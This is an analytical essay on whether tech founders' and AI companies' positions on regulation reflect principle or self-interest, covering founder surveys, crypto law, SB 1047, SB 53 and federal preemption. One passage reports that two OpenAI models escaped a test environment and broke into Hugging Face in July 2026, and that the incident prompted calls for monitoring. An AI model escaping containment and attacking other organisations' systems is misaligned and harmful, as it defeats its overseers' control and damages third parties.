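Zuckerberg, Srinivasan and Karp have explained their politics at length, but most founders never do. The best evidence about the others is the survey in which Broockman and colleagues asked technology founders, political donors and ordinary Americans the same questions. It included experiments intended to distinguish a general belief in markets from a wish to protect the technology industry.

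The researchers theorized that political views come from predispositions, which are lasting values or attitudes that shape people's opinions on many separate policies and also influence which careers they choose. Someone who admires entrepreneurs may be more likely than others both to start a company and to dislike rules on business. If founders disliked those rules before they started their companies, the companies' profits can't have caused the dislike.

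### Who answered

Broockman and colleagues drew a random sample of 8,499 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They ran trial surveys with some of the sample, registered their predictions, and then emailed 4,245 people they had not yet contacted. In the last week of February 2017, 691 (16%) replied. The results cover the 603 who were American citizens or lived in the United States. Most respondents were millionaires, and their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion from investors.

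The survey compared founders with 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public. Each donor had given to only one of the two main parties in records going back to 1978, so founders may look more unusual beside them than they would beside less partisan donors. Only about 70 members of the public said they were millionaires, so the survey gives just a rough idea of how founders differ from other rich people.

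The founders who replied closely resembled the whole Crunchbase sample in race, sex and the money they had raised. But only 5.4% of their companies had gone public or been sold, compared with 16.0% of the whole sample, probably because the researchers had out-of-date email addresses for founders who had left their companies. This gap matters because founders who have sold their companies no longer have a business to protect. If they disliked regulation as much as founders still running companies, self-interest would be a less likely explanation.

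### Taxes without tight rules

One question offered four combinations of regulation and redistribution and asked which came closest to the respondent's view.

| Government should... | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% |
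| Not regulate tightly, but tax the wealthy | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% |
| Regulate tightly, but not tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% |

Founders were the only group in which a majority chose the combination of taxes and light regulation. Broockman and colleagues had predicted this in writing, so they did not simply search the answers for a striking pattern. But the result is less dramatic than it looks, because the word "tightly" meant that someone who wanted moderate regulation would also have had to choose one of the "not tightly" options.

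Founders were firmest about employment. Asked whether it was too hard or too easy to fire workers, with no option for "about right", 82% said too hard, about 50 percentage points more than among Democrats. Among founders, 74% thought labour unions had too much influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors and 33% of ordinary Democrats. And 70% of founders thought ride-hailing services such as Uber should not have to follow the same rules as taxis.

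Their support for redistribution was just as broad. Some 82% wanted the government to ensure that everyone had health insurance even if taxes had to rise, and 59% wanted more federal spending on the poor, while only 6% wanted less. Large majorities also supported income taxes on people earning more than $250,000 or $1 million, but the registered questionnaire asked about "raising tax money through" these taxes, so a founder content with existing rates could have agreed.

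Founders cared more about living standards than about equality itself. Ferenstein reported in Brookings that 80% would choose economic growth over policies that made incomes more equal but slowed growth. They seem to have wanted markets to produce as much as possible and government to share out some of the proceeds.

Few founders accepted pure libertarianism. In the survey, 23.5% of them said they would like a society where "government does nothing except provide national defense and police protection", compared with 68.4% of Republican donors and 5.1% of Democratic donors. But the question may not measure philosophy well, because 43.8% of ordinary Democrats also agreed, and most of them wanted tight regulation and taxes on the wealthy. Some may have been responding to the end of the survey's sentence, which was about leaving people alone to earn what they could.

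Founders' combination of views has been called "liberaltarian", a term that Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, used for people who are liberal on trade, taxes and social issues but conservative on regulation. The name is convenient, but it suggests that libertarian philosophy influences founders more than their answers support. A European social democrat who wants high taxes, generous benefits and rules that make it easy to dismiss workers would also fit the description.

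### Florists and Uber

The researchers used surge pricing, Uber's practice of charging more when demand is high, to test whether founders were defending their own industry. They asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise its prices on a holiday, and the other half whether it was fair for flower sellers to do so. Someone who believed in market prices should accept both increases, while someone who only wanted to help technology companies should be more willing to accept Uber's.

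Among founders, 93% thought Uber's higher prices were fair and 96% thought the florists' were, compared with 43% and 39% of ordinary Democrats. Founders had no obvious stake in the price of flowers, so this is good evidence that they hold a general belief about prices.

The test was less able to detect self-interest because 96% of founders already accepted higher prices from a florist, leaving few whose answers could be changed by a fondness for Uber. A question that divided founders more evenly would have made bias easier to detect. The founders' answers are also only moderately unusual when compared with those of Democratic donors, who are richer and more politically active than other Democrats. Among these donors, 79% thought the florists' prices were fair.

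Views about fairness also differ from views about regulation. Someone may think it unfair for a florist to double his prices on Valentine's Day and still not want a law against it, or think surge pricing is fair and still want Uber to insure its drivers properly. Founders' answers to the florist question therefore show what they believe about prices, but not whether they would oppose a rule on the safety of medicines or the privacy of data.

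### Technology, banks and medicines

In a second experiment, respondents were asked directly whether they agreed that government regulation does more harm than good. The survey randomly varied whether the statement was about business in general or about the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 4, where a higher number means more agreement.

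| Regulation of... | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| The technology industry | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| The financial industry | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| The pharmaceutical industry | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

Founders objected more to regulation when asked about their own industry. Their average rose by 0.28, as we would expect if they were self-interested. But it also rose by 0.19 among ordinary Democrats and by 0.46 among Democratic donors, who mostly had no technology company to protect. Broockman and colleagues conclude that many Americans in 2017 thought technology regulation was especially harmful, and that founders were not unusual in thinking so.

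This is a fair reply to the charge of special pleading, but the same figures are hard to reconcile with the theory of predispositions. When asked about regulation, founders were no more hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulating business in general, and less hostile to regulating banks or medicines. If founders had a general dislike of regulation, it should have appeared in these answers.

A possible explanation is that people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, especially if they seldom think about the subject. That would explain why ordinary Democrats readily agreed that regulation is harmful and that government should do almost nothing, although most chose tight regulation when they had to pick among four policies. If so, comparing one group's answers about different industries is more reliable than comparing the answers of different groups. Founders' answers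 about technology and finance differed by 0.78, twice the difference among ordinary Democrats but the same as among Democratic donors. So even this comparison does not settle whether founders were protecting their industry.

The researchers had planned a more direct test. Their registered questionnaire included a question about tax breaks, which randomly varied whether a technology company or another company would benefit. They expected founders to be more favorable when it was a technology company, and wrote that this would show self-interest or loyalty to the industry. The article does not report how founders answered.

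### Six industries

The survey also asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in several areas. Broockman and colleagues compared three technology topics (drones, self-driving cars and the data that internet companies hold) with three others (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). They had not planned this comparison in advance and added it after a reviewer's comment. They scored answers 0 for more regulation, 0.5 for no change and 1 for less.

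Founders opposed regulation more than Democrats did, and by nearly the same amount on technology as on other topics. Democrats averaged 0.20 and founders 0.28 on topics outside technology, compared with 0.25 and 0.35 on technology. The gap was only 0.012 larger on technology, which could easily be chance. But the estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be about 0.04, half as large as founders' general difference from Democrats.

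The comparison combines Democratic donors with ordinary Democrats. Since the donors were much friendlier to regulation in the wording experiment, they may account for most of the difference. Comparing founders with each group separately would be more informative.

Surprisingly, founders on the whole wanted some new rules on drones, self-driving cars and data, though they were less eager for them than Democrats were. An average score below 0.5 means that more answers called for an increase in regulation than for a decrease. The founders' average of 0.35 for technology implies a gap of about 30 percentage points.

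Founders' conservative reputation must therefore come mainly from their answers to other questions, about Uber, "gig" workers and dismissals. On the combined scale for all the regulation questions, founders were more opposed to regulation than ordinary Republicans and almost as opposed as Republican donors. More precisely, they wanted freedom to set prices and to hire and fire, but were fairly relaxed about new rules on products. Since founders are employers, freedom to hire and fire would also serve their own interests.

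The answers on unions partly count against that interpretation. The survey randomly asked some people about unions in private companies and others about unions of government workers. Of the founders asked about private unions, 76% wanted them to lose influence. So did 72% of those asked about public unions, even though a public union, such as a teachers' union, can't organise a software company's staff. But public unions also campaign for laws that private employers dislike, so founders have some interest in weakening them.

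### Students who had not yet founded anything

If a belief in markets leads people into the technology industry, students about to enter the industry should already hold that belief. In March 2018 Broockman and colleagues surveyed undergraduates at Stanford University, which has produced more founders of technology companies than any other American university. They received replies from 158 computer science students and 76 biology students, about half of those contacted in each subject.

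Among the computer scientists, 57% favored the combination of taxes and light regulation, almost the same share as among founders, compared with only 39% of the biologists. The computer scientists also resembled founders in their views on pricing, and about 94% accepted florists charging higher prices. Since the computer scientists and biologists attended the same selective university and studied science, a good education alone cannot explain the difference between them.

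On most questions about regulation, however, the computer scientists fell between the biologists and the founders. On a combined scale of opposition to regulation from 0 to 1, biologists averaged 0.38, computer scientists 0.46 and founders 0.60. A little over a third of the gap between biologists and founders therefore existed before anyone had started a career. The rest could come from running a company, or from differences between the computer science students who later start companies and the majority who don't.

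The computer science students and the founders differed most on unions. About 26% of the computer science students wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, compared with about 20% of the biology students and 76% of the founders. Broockman and colleagues suggest that the students had little direct experience of unions. Dislike of unions apparently develops later, when people become employers and have both experience of unions and a financial interest.

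Critics can object that a 20-year-old student who hopes to found the next Uber already has a reason to dislike rules on ride-hailing. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that such a student should also oppose taxes on the wealthy and has no reason to care how florists are regulated. This reply is persuasive against calculated self-interest as an explanation, but less persuasive against the influence of the place, since a computer science student at Stanford may pick up the industry's opinions from teachers, visiting founders and friends long before graduation.

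Malhotra's later research offers some evidence that experience is the cause. He and his co-authors found that small business owners were more likely to support right-wing parties, and that the kind of person who goes into business could not fully explain this. They concluded that owning a business leads people to adopt conservative views on regulation. Stanford GSB's *A Closer Look at Small Business Owners Reveals Their Political Preferences* reports that Malhotra had expected personality to be the reason but found that it was not.

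Experience can sincerely change a person's beliefs about regulation. A shopkeeper who has spent a weekend filling in forms may oppose regulation because it costs her money, but she may also have learned something true about forms that her customers do not know. She may then apply what she learned to businesses in which she has no stake. If founders learned their views this way, they could give the same answers about Uber and florists without having held those views at 20.

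The survey's measure of predisposition, a single question about whether entrepreneurs get too much credit, does not settle whether founders' beliefs go beyond their own interests. Founders mostly thought entrepreneurs did not get too much credit, which is unsurprising because the question was about people like themselves. Among the general public, answers accounted for only about 2% of the variation in opposition to regulation. One question is a crude measure, but a belief strong enough to explain founders' politics should probably account for more than that.

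Broockman and colleagues found that founders were more opposed to regulation than Democrats of similar age, sex, education and income, and that the difference was equally large among people with the same postal code. Neither wealth nor living in northern California is therefore enough to explain the difference.

### Would a selfish founder accept the taxes?

Founders' support for taxes seems to be the best evidence that they think beyond their own interests. Broockman and Malhotra argued in *America's tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (Good Authority, 2017) that wealthy founders, like other voters, "don't just vote their pocket books". But a founder with no belief in markets could still resent regulation more than taxation because it can cost more, as when a two-year delay cost the investor in the earlier example more than a 20% tax.

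However, the survey let founders reject both the tax and the rule. A founder who cared only about money would have done so, but only 19.3% did. A critic who defends the selfish interpretation has to explain why the others were willing to pay.

Founders may have supported the taxes because they expected to gain from what the money would buy. Broockman and colleagues mention that a stronger safety net might give the industry a more capable workforce. Public health insurance would also make it less risky for an engineer with children to leave Microsoft for a start-up. Founders could also have accepted taxes in fair exchange for light regulation, since voters who feel secure may be less inclined to demand rules against firing people. The survey had no questions about either motive.

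Another answer is that the taxes in the survey would not have applied to most of a founder's wealth. The questions were about income, but founders usually own shares, and they owe no income tax on a rise in the shares' value until they sell. Seven years later, Andreessen called a proposed 25% tax on such unrealised gains "the final straw" in his quarrel with the Biden administration, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). He is much richer than the typical respondent, but his reaction suggests that a question about taxing shares would have been a harder test of whether founders' beliefs go beyond their own interests.

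Founders can also endorse higher taxes in a survey without having to pay them. Their votes are slightly better evidence. In 2016, 75.2% supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8% supported Donald Trump. But some may have chosen Clinton for her views on abortion or immigration, despite the prospect of higher taxes.

Ferenstein responded to the charge of opportunism in a piece for Brookings, saying that dozens of founders had described to him in interviews a coherent philosophy held together by optimism about the future. Coherence doesn't rule out self-interest, but the founders' support for taxes is easier to explain if most of them sincerely wanted some redistribution. Self-interest better explains what they wanted in exchange, which was freedom in how they treat workers.

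A better survey would ask founders to choose between a delay and a tax that would cost them the same amount, then vary the two costs. If founders opposed only the option that was more expensive for their own company, that would support the opportunistic explanation. If they consistently preferred the tax, even when it cost more, a belief in markets would be the better explanation.

### Employees and their bosses

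Founders' opinions are a poor guide to those of their employees. Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling (2023) used political donations to compare American technology workers with employees in other industries. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling says that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no other workers were as anti-establishment, by which he means distrustful of established authority and the ruling class. Technology workers also gave Bernie Sanders unusually strong support in 2020, according to the institute's *Why AI is so alert to racism*.

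Bosses in the technology industry were more conservative than their employees, though less so than bosses in other industries. Because the employees were so far to the left, the gap between the two groups was the fourth largest among 18 sectors. Selling attributes the employees' views to their profession rather than their employers, and suggests that the gap may help explain the industry's many protests and whistleblowers.

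Donations show general political sympathies, not opinions about particular rules. An engineer may give to Sanders because of his health policy and still dislike a law that delays her product. Donors also care more about politics than most of their colleagues do.

A survey on regulation itself had broadly similar results. In 2020, the venture capital firm Index Ventures and the survey company Qualtrics questioned 1,275 people. A third were students, a third worked at technology companies with fewer than 1,500 staff, and a third at large ones. *Majority of tech employees and potential founders say big tech needs more regulation* (Shen, 2020) reports that 81% thought big technology companies needed more regulation. Their main worries were the use and security of personal data and the moderation of content.

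This is more consistent with the founder survey than it seems. Most of the people in the Index Ventures survey did not work for the large companies they wanted to regulate, and some may have hoped to compete with them. Index Ventures had a similar interest. One of its partners told Shen that investors were avoiding consumer start-ups because the largest companies left too little room for them. The founders surveyed in 2017 also wanted somewhat more regulation of technology products, and objected most strongly to rules on employment.

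Leaders and staff remained politically divided. According to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*, employees of Meta, Alphabet and Apple gave overwhelmingly to Democratic candidates in 2024, but the chief executives of all three companies attended Trump's inauguration the following January. The New Republic's *The Stark Political Divide Between Tech CEOs and Their Employees* criticizes journalists for having long let executives speak for the whole industry. It describes employees at Amazon and Google who wanted a say in what they built. They were demanding more control over managers, not less government.

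### Technology workers in Europe

Technology workers in other countries should resemble the Americans if technical work attracts the same kind of person everywhere or teaches everyone the same politics. In *The high-tech elite?*, Be'ery and Epstein (2025) studied European technology workers using a large survey that ran from 2012 to 2020. These workers valued openness to change, individual freedom and the welfare of all people, and cared less than others about tradition and conformity.

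The difference was mainly between software developers and everybody else, as people who worked in technology but did not write software had much the same values as other managers and professionals. BFHU's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future* (2025) adds that the workforce is young, educated, wealthy and predominantly male, which may account for some of its distinctive values. The study measured broad values rather than developers' views on regulation.

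A related paper that did look at policies, *Let that sink in* (Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2025), found that technology workers outside the United States tended to share their American counterparts' liberal views on cultural questions, but not their economic preferences or their distrust of the establishment. So working with computers does not seem to produce a particular view of markets by itself. American politics, or the chance of becoming very rich in an American start-up, may matter more. The paper studied employees, however, so a survey of European founders would be a better test.

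None of this research has followed the same people from school into the industry, so it cannot show whether tech workers arrived with their views or acquired them at work. The same three researchers have begun such a study, described in *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve*, using a long-running German survey to track people's goals and party preferences before university, during it and after they start work. The theory of predispositions will gain support if future developers already differ from their classmates at school, but experience or interest will be a more likely explanation if the difference appears only after a few years in the job.

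### How old the evidence is

Broockman and colleagues surveyed founders a month after Trump first took office, before Europe began to enforce its data protection law and before the disputes over AI regulation. They asked about Uber, drones and self-driving cars. Founders may think differently about a law that requires safety tests for AI, or about government attempts to block the sale of their companies.

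Malhotra suspected in 2023 that leading figures in technology had moved right on some newer issues, including Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence. No published survey of founders since 2024 appears to repeat the 2017 design, with its comparison groups and questions about other industries. It is therefore unknown whether most founders still favour both higher taxes and light regulation.

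The nearest substitute is a poll of investors from August 2024. VCs for Kamala's *Introduction* (2024) explains that the organisers surveyed only the more than 800 venture investors who had signed a pledge to support Kamala Harris for president. Of those who answered, 98% said that a few billionaires could not accurately represent their views, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024). This result was almost inevitable, because the respondents had just signed a public pledge against the candidate whom several famous billionaires supported.

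## Do companies' positions change with what a rule would cost them?

Surveys can show what founders think about rules in general, but a company has to respond to a particular bill, and it can estimate what the bill would cost. The opportunistic explanation predicts that the company's position will change with that estimate, while the libertarian and technocratic explanations predict a steadier position.

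### Facebook asks for rules

In 2019 Zuckerberg called for internet regulation covering harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability. Early in 2018, however, Facebook had given $200,000 to a campaign against a proposed privacy measure in California. It stopped supporting the campaign that April, weeks after newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

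Zuckerberg wanted privacy rules modelled on GDPR, which already applied to Facebook in Europe. The company had already built the consent screens and download tools, so using them in America would have added little engineering cost, although stricter consent might have reduced its advertising income. In March 2021 he told a House committee that platforms should keep Section 230's protection only if they could show that they had systems for finding and removing illegal posts, which Facebook already had. He added that the standard could depend on a platform's size, which weakens the charge that he wanted to drive out small rivals.

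Zuckerberg's support for data portability is harder to explain as self-interest, because portability helps users leave Facebook. But he asked only for a right to move data, not for a duty to let people on other networks exchange messages with Facebook users, which would have made leaving much easier.

The company, by then called Meta, later supported a rule that other companies would have to carry out. In November 2023 it proposed that app stores should get a parent's approval before a young teenager downloads an app. Apple and Google run the main stores, so they would do the checking and take the blame for mistakes. Utah passed a law of this kind in 2025, and Meta praised it. A good argument for the idea is that a parent could set the controls once instead of in every app. However, NetChoice, a trade body to which Meta belongs, fought the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would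 have put duties on the social networks themselves.

### A separate law for cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency companies' main demand was a new federal law that would classify most digital tokens separately from securities and put them under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a much smaller agency than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to register and disclose their finances, and the SEC held that most tokens were securities too. Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, petitioned the SEC for new rules in 2022, and the SEC sued it in 2023 for running an unregistered exchange.

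This resembles Uber's campaign for its own legal category. A consistent libertarian would also have wanted to free a baker who sells shares in her shop to her customers from the same rules.

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which covers stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every token and publish their reserves monthly. The cost was low for Circle, which already held such reserves. It was higher for Tether, the largest issuer, which was based abroad and kept part of its reserves in bitcoin, gold and loans. The act also forbids issuers to pay interest. Coinbase, which receives a share of the income from Circle's stablecoin, supported the act, although its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had argued against the interest ban. The act left exchanges such as Coinbase free to pay their customers rewards.

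The next bill, a Senate draft from January 2026 on regulating exchanges, would have restricted those rewards. Banks wanted the restriction because they feared losing deposits. Coinbase had earned $355 million from stablecoins in the third quarter of 2025, about a fifth of its revenue. Armstrong withdrew the company's support and said he would rather have no bill than a bad one. He had other objections, including the draft's treatment of shares in token form, so the rewards may not have been his only reason. But Coinbase had accepted a ban on payments by issuers and rejected a limit on payments by exchanges, as the opportunistic account would predict.

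### A licence in Washington and a lighter law in Brussels

In May 2023, when OpenAI had the leading model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability, set safety standards and withdraw licences from developers that broke them. Independent experts would audit the systems, and small developers below the threshold would be exempt. Licensing is one of the strictest kinds of regulation, but it can protect an incumbent better than a disclosure rule can, because competitors without a licence can't sell their products at all.

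An IBM executive at the same hearing opposed creating a new agency and wanted government to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring, instead of the underlying models. Her position is harder to explain by self-interest, since IBM sold AI for such uses.

In Europe, OpenAI faced a law that legislators had already drafted, the EU's AI Act. The act imposes documentation, human oversight and other duties on "high-risk" systems, and some legislators wanted to include general-purpose systems in that category. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its text generator, was not itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in risky ways. TIME published the paper in June 2023. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), the final act put general-purpose models on a separate track, with extra safety duties for those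 trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The two positions are compatible, although critics saw hypocrisy in them. Someone can want licences for future systems that might help build a biological weapon and also think that GPT-3 does not need the same controls as software that screens job applicants. OpenAI looks worse when its proposal is compared with the European draft law. Altman's licence would have cost the company nothing until Congress acted, while the European duties could have applied to a product already on sale.

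### SB 1047

California soon offered AI companies a concrete safety bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, so only the largest developers would have paid directly. As Chun and colleagues describe the final version, a developer would have had to:

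- write and follow a safety and security protocol,
- be able to shut the model down completely,
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026,
- report safety incidents within 72 hours, and
- protect employees who reported dangers.

The state's attorney general could sue, with penalties based on the cost of the computing power used in training.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks, that "a patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision. He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to California's role in enforcement but did not say that any particular duty was too expensive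 or would fail. Chun and colleagues mistakenly list OpenAI among the bill's supporters, although the subject line of its letter ends with "OPPOSE".

Anthropic bargained instead. In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. It wanted the bill not to prescribe safety measures or penalise companies before any harm had occurred. It also asked legislators to drop a planned state agency, allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and narrow the protections for whistleblowers. These changes would have reduced Anthropic's costs as well as its competitors'.

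One part of Anthropic's proposal would have increased its own costs. Anthropic wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if weaknesses in their safety plans contributed to it, even if somebody else misused the model. It argued that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but a developer can train an AI system to refuse. Ball's scheme, by contrast, would protect certified developers from lawsuits over misuse. Anthropic may have expected its safety plan to look better in court than its rivals' plans, but a single judgment after a catastrophe could still have ruined the company.

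Legislators adopted many of the changes, but not all. This reduced the bill's cost, and Anthropic then gave it cautious approval. On 21 August its chief executive, Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic (2024) called the burden feasible for companies like itself and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it regulated models according to their size and computing power instead of how people would use them.

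The cost of the rule explains some companies' positions better than others. According to ThePrint, Meta wrote that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Meta had unusually strong reasons to worry because it gave away the weights of its models, the numbers that let anyone run them, and so had less control over misuse than companies that kept theirs private. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all adopted safety plans similar to those in the bill, so the bill's plans would have cost them little extra. Even so, OpenAI opposed the bill, Google wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Anthropic moved towards support.

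Defenders of the opportunistic account can reply that Anthropic sells its models partly on a reputation for safety. This is plausible, but OpenAI also wanted customers to trust it, and nobody had measured what supporting the bill would be worth to either company.

Elon Musk's support is also hard to explain by cost. His company xAI had not published a safety plan by August 2024, so it probably had more work to do than OpenAI. Musk was suing OpenAI and may have enjoyed opposing it, but he had been warning about AI for a decade.

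Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* describes how start-ups and venture investors also fought the bill. Few start-ups would ever spend $100 million on training. They and their investors may have opposed the bill on principle, but they also had an indirect interest, because many start-ups build products on free models from companies such as Meta, which might have stopped releasing them.

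### SB 53 and OpenAI's change of mind

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less. The version Newsom signed in September 2025 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not require outside audits. Companies usually have 15 days to report an incident, as Anthropic had wanted in 2024, but only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

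Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other leading developers already followed (Anthropic, 2025). Its stated reason for still wanting a law was that competition could tempt companies to weaken their voluntary safety programmes. If one company spends two extra months testing a model, another can win its customers in the meantime. A rule that binds both removes that temptation for a sincere company as well as for a selfish one that has already paid for its tests.

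OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before Newsom signed it. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Newsom that August to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with the agency, so it would have had almost nothing more to do. Meta had refused to sign the code.

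A year later OpenAI wanted a stronger law. In July 2026 two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California's law did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in, because it did not cover such incidents during testing. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and in August asked the state to strengthen cybersecurity rules and to make developers monitor models during training and testing for attacks on other organisations' systems.

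By then OpenAI had begun to pay for these safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If monitoring cost $50 million to build and $5 million a year to run, a company that had already built it would pay $5 million in the first year under the new rule, while a competitor starting from nothing would pay $55 million. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could become a "moat" around established developers but might also be necessary.

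The barrier would keep out few small companies unless legislators lowered the $500 million threshold. OpenAI has instead asked for mandatory national rules that cover a handful of leading laboratories and exempt start-ups (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Any advantage would therefore be over other large developers, some of which have disclosed similar break-outs and may have started building the same safeguards.

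Lehane also endorsed four more California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. He said the company had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. One of the bills requires companies that make custom DNA to screen customers' orders, which costs OpenAI nothing. Another, SB 1119, requires age checks, risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use. OpenAI had a very large consumer business, so this rule probably costs the company more than it costs developers that sell mainly to businesses. In its letter of support, OpenAI (2026) said the bill built on measures the company had already advanced through its products.

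OpenAI may have changed its position because complying would cost it less now that it was already building the safeguards, because it had seen its own models break into another company, or both. In The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

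### Stopping the states

Those attempts concerned preemption, in which a national law prevents states from making their own rules on the same matter. If 50 states each demand a different safety report costing $1 million, a developer pays $50 million. A single national report might cost $2 million even if it is twice as thorough. Preemption can therefore save money even for a company that supports strict rules. It can save more if no national rule replaces the state laws.

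In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years but set no national safety standard for AI developers. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in a newspaper article and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the ban after opponents warned that it would endanger children online, according to K-12 Dive.

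President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every such federal move since then.

A draft bill of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) attributes it to Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A bill like this is a better test of motive than the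 ten-year ban, because a company that only wants one consistent rule should accept the audits, while one that wants no rule should try to remove the audits and keep the freeze.

Libertarians have reasons to disagree with one another about preemption. They may welcome a national law that removes 50 states' restrictions, but such a law also ends the competition between governments that Patri Friedman hoped for. The usual reply to this objection is that a company can't escape California's rules by moving to Texas if it still wants Californian customers.

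OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. In August 2025 it warned that state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). By September 2026 Lehane wanted states to keep passing similar laws until Congress acted, which he called "reverse federalism". Complying with these laws became cheaper as New York and Illinois followed California, because a company can reuse much of its work when state laws are similar. But *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was also funding a super PAC that wanted state laws preempted.

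### A promise to the White House

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, while the White House considered making the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

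The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check.

SB 1047 also included outside audits. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Google and Meta criticised it. All three accepted audits in 2026, when no attorney general could sue them for failing one. The absence of penalties may explain the change, but two years of progress in AI could also have changed their minds, and few companies would want to refuse a president in public. Because all six companies signed, the accord is little evidence of how their motives differ. It would be better evidence if Congress added penalties and some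 of the companies withdrew.

### Proposals to slow down

By the autumn of 2026 several AI companies were talking about slowing their own progress. Any company can slow down without a rule, but it then risks losing customers to those that continue. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that competition could push developers to release models quickly and neglect safety research. The companies could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output.

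On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the parent of xAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint pause would spare each leading company the expense of trying to overtake the others, and customers would wait longer for better products. But similar public statements do not prove an agreement, since each company may have reached the same opinion separately.

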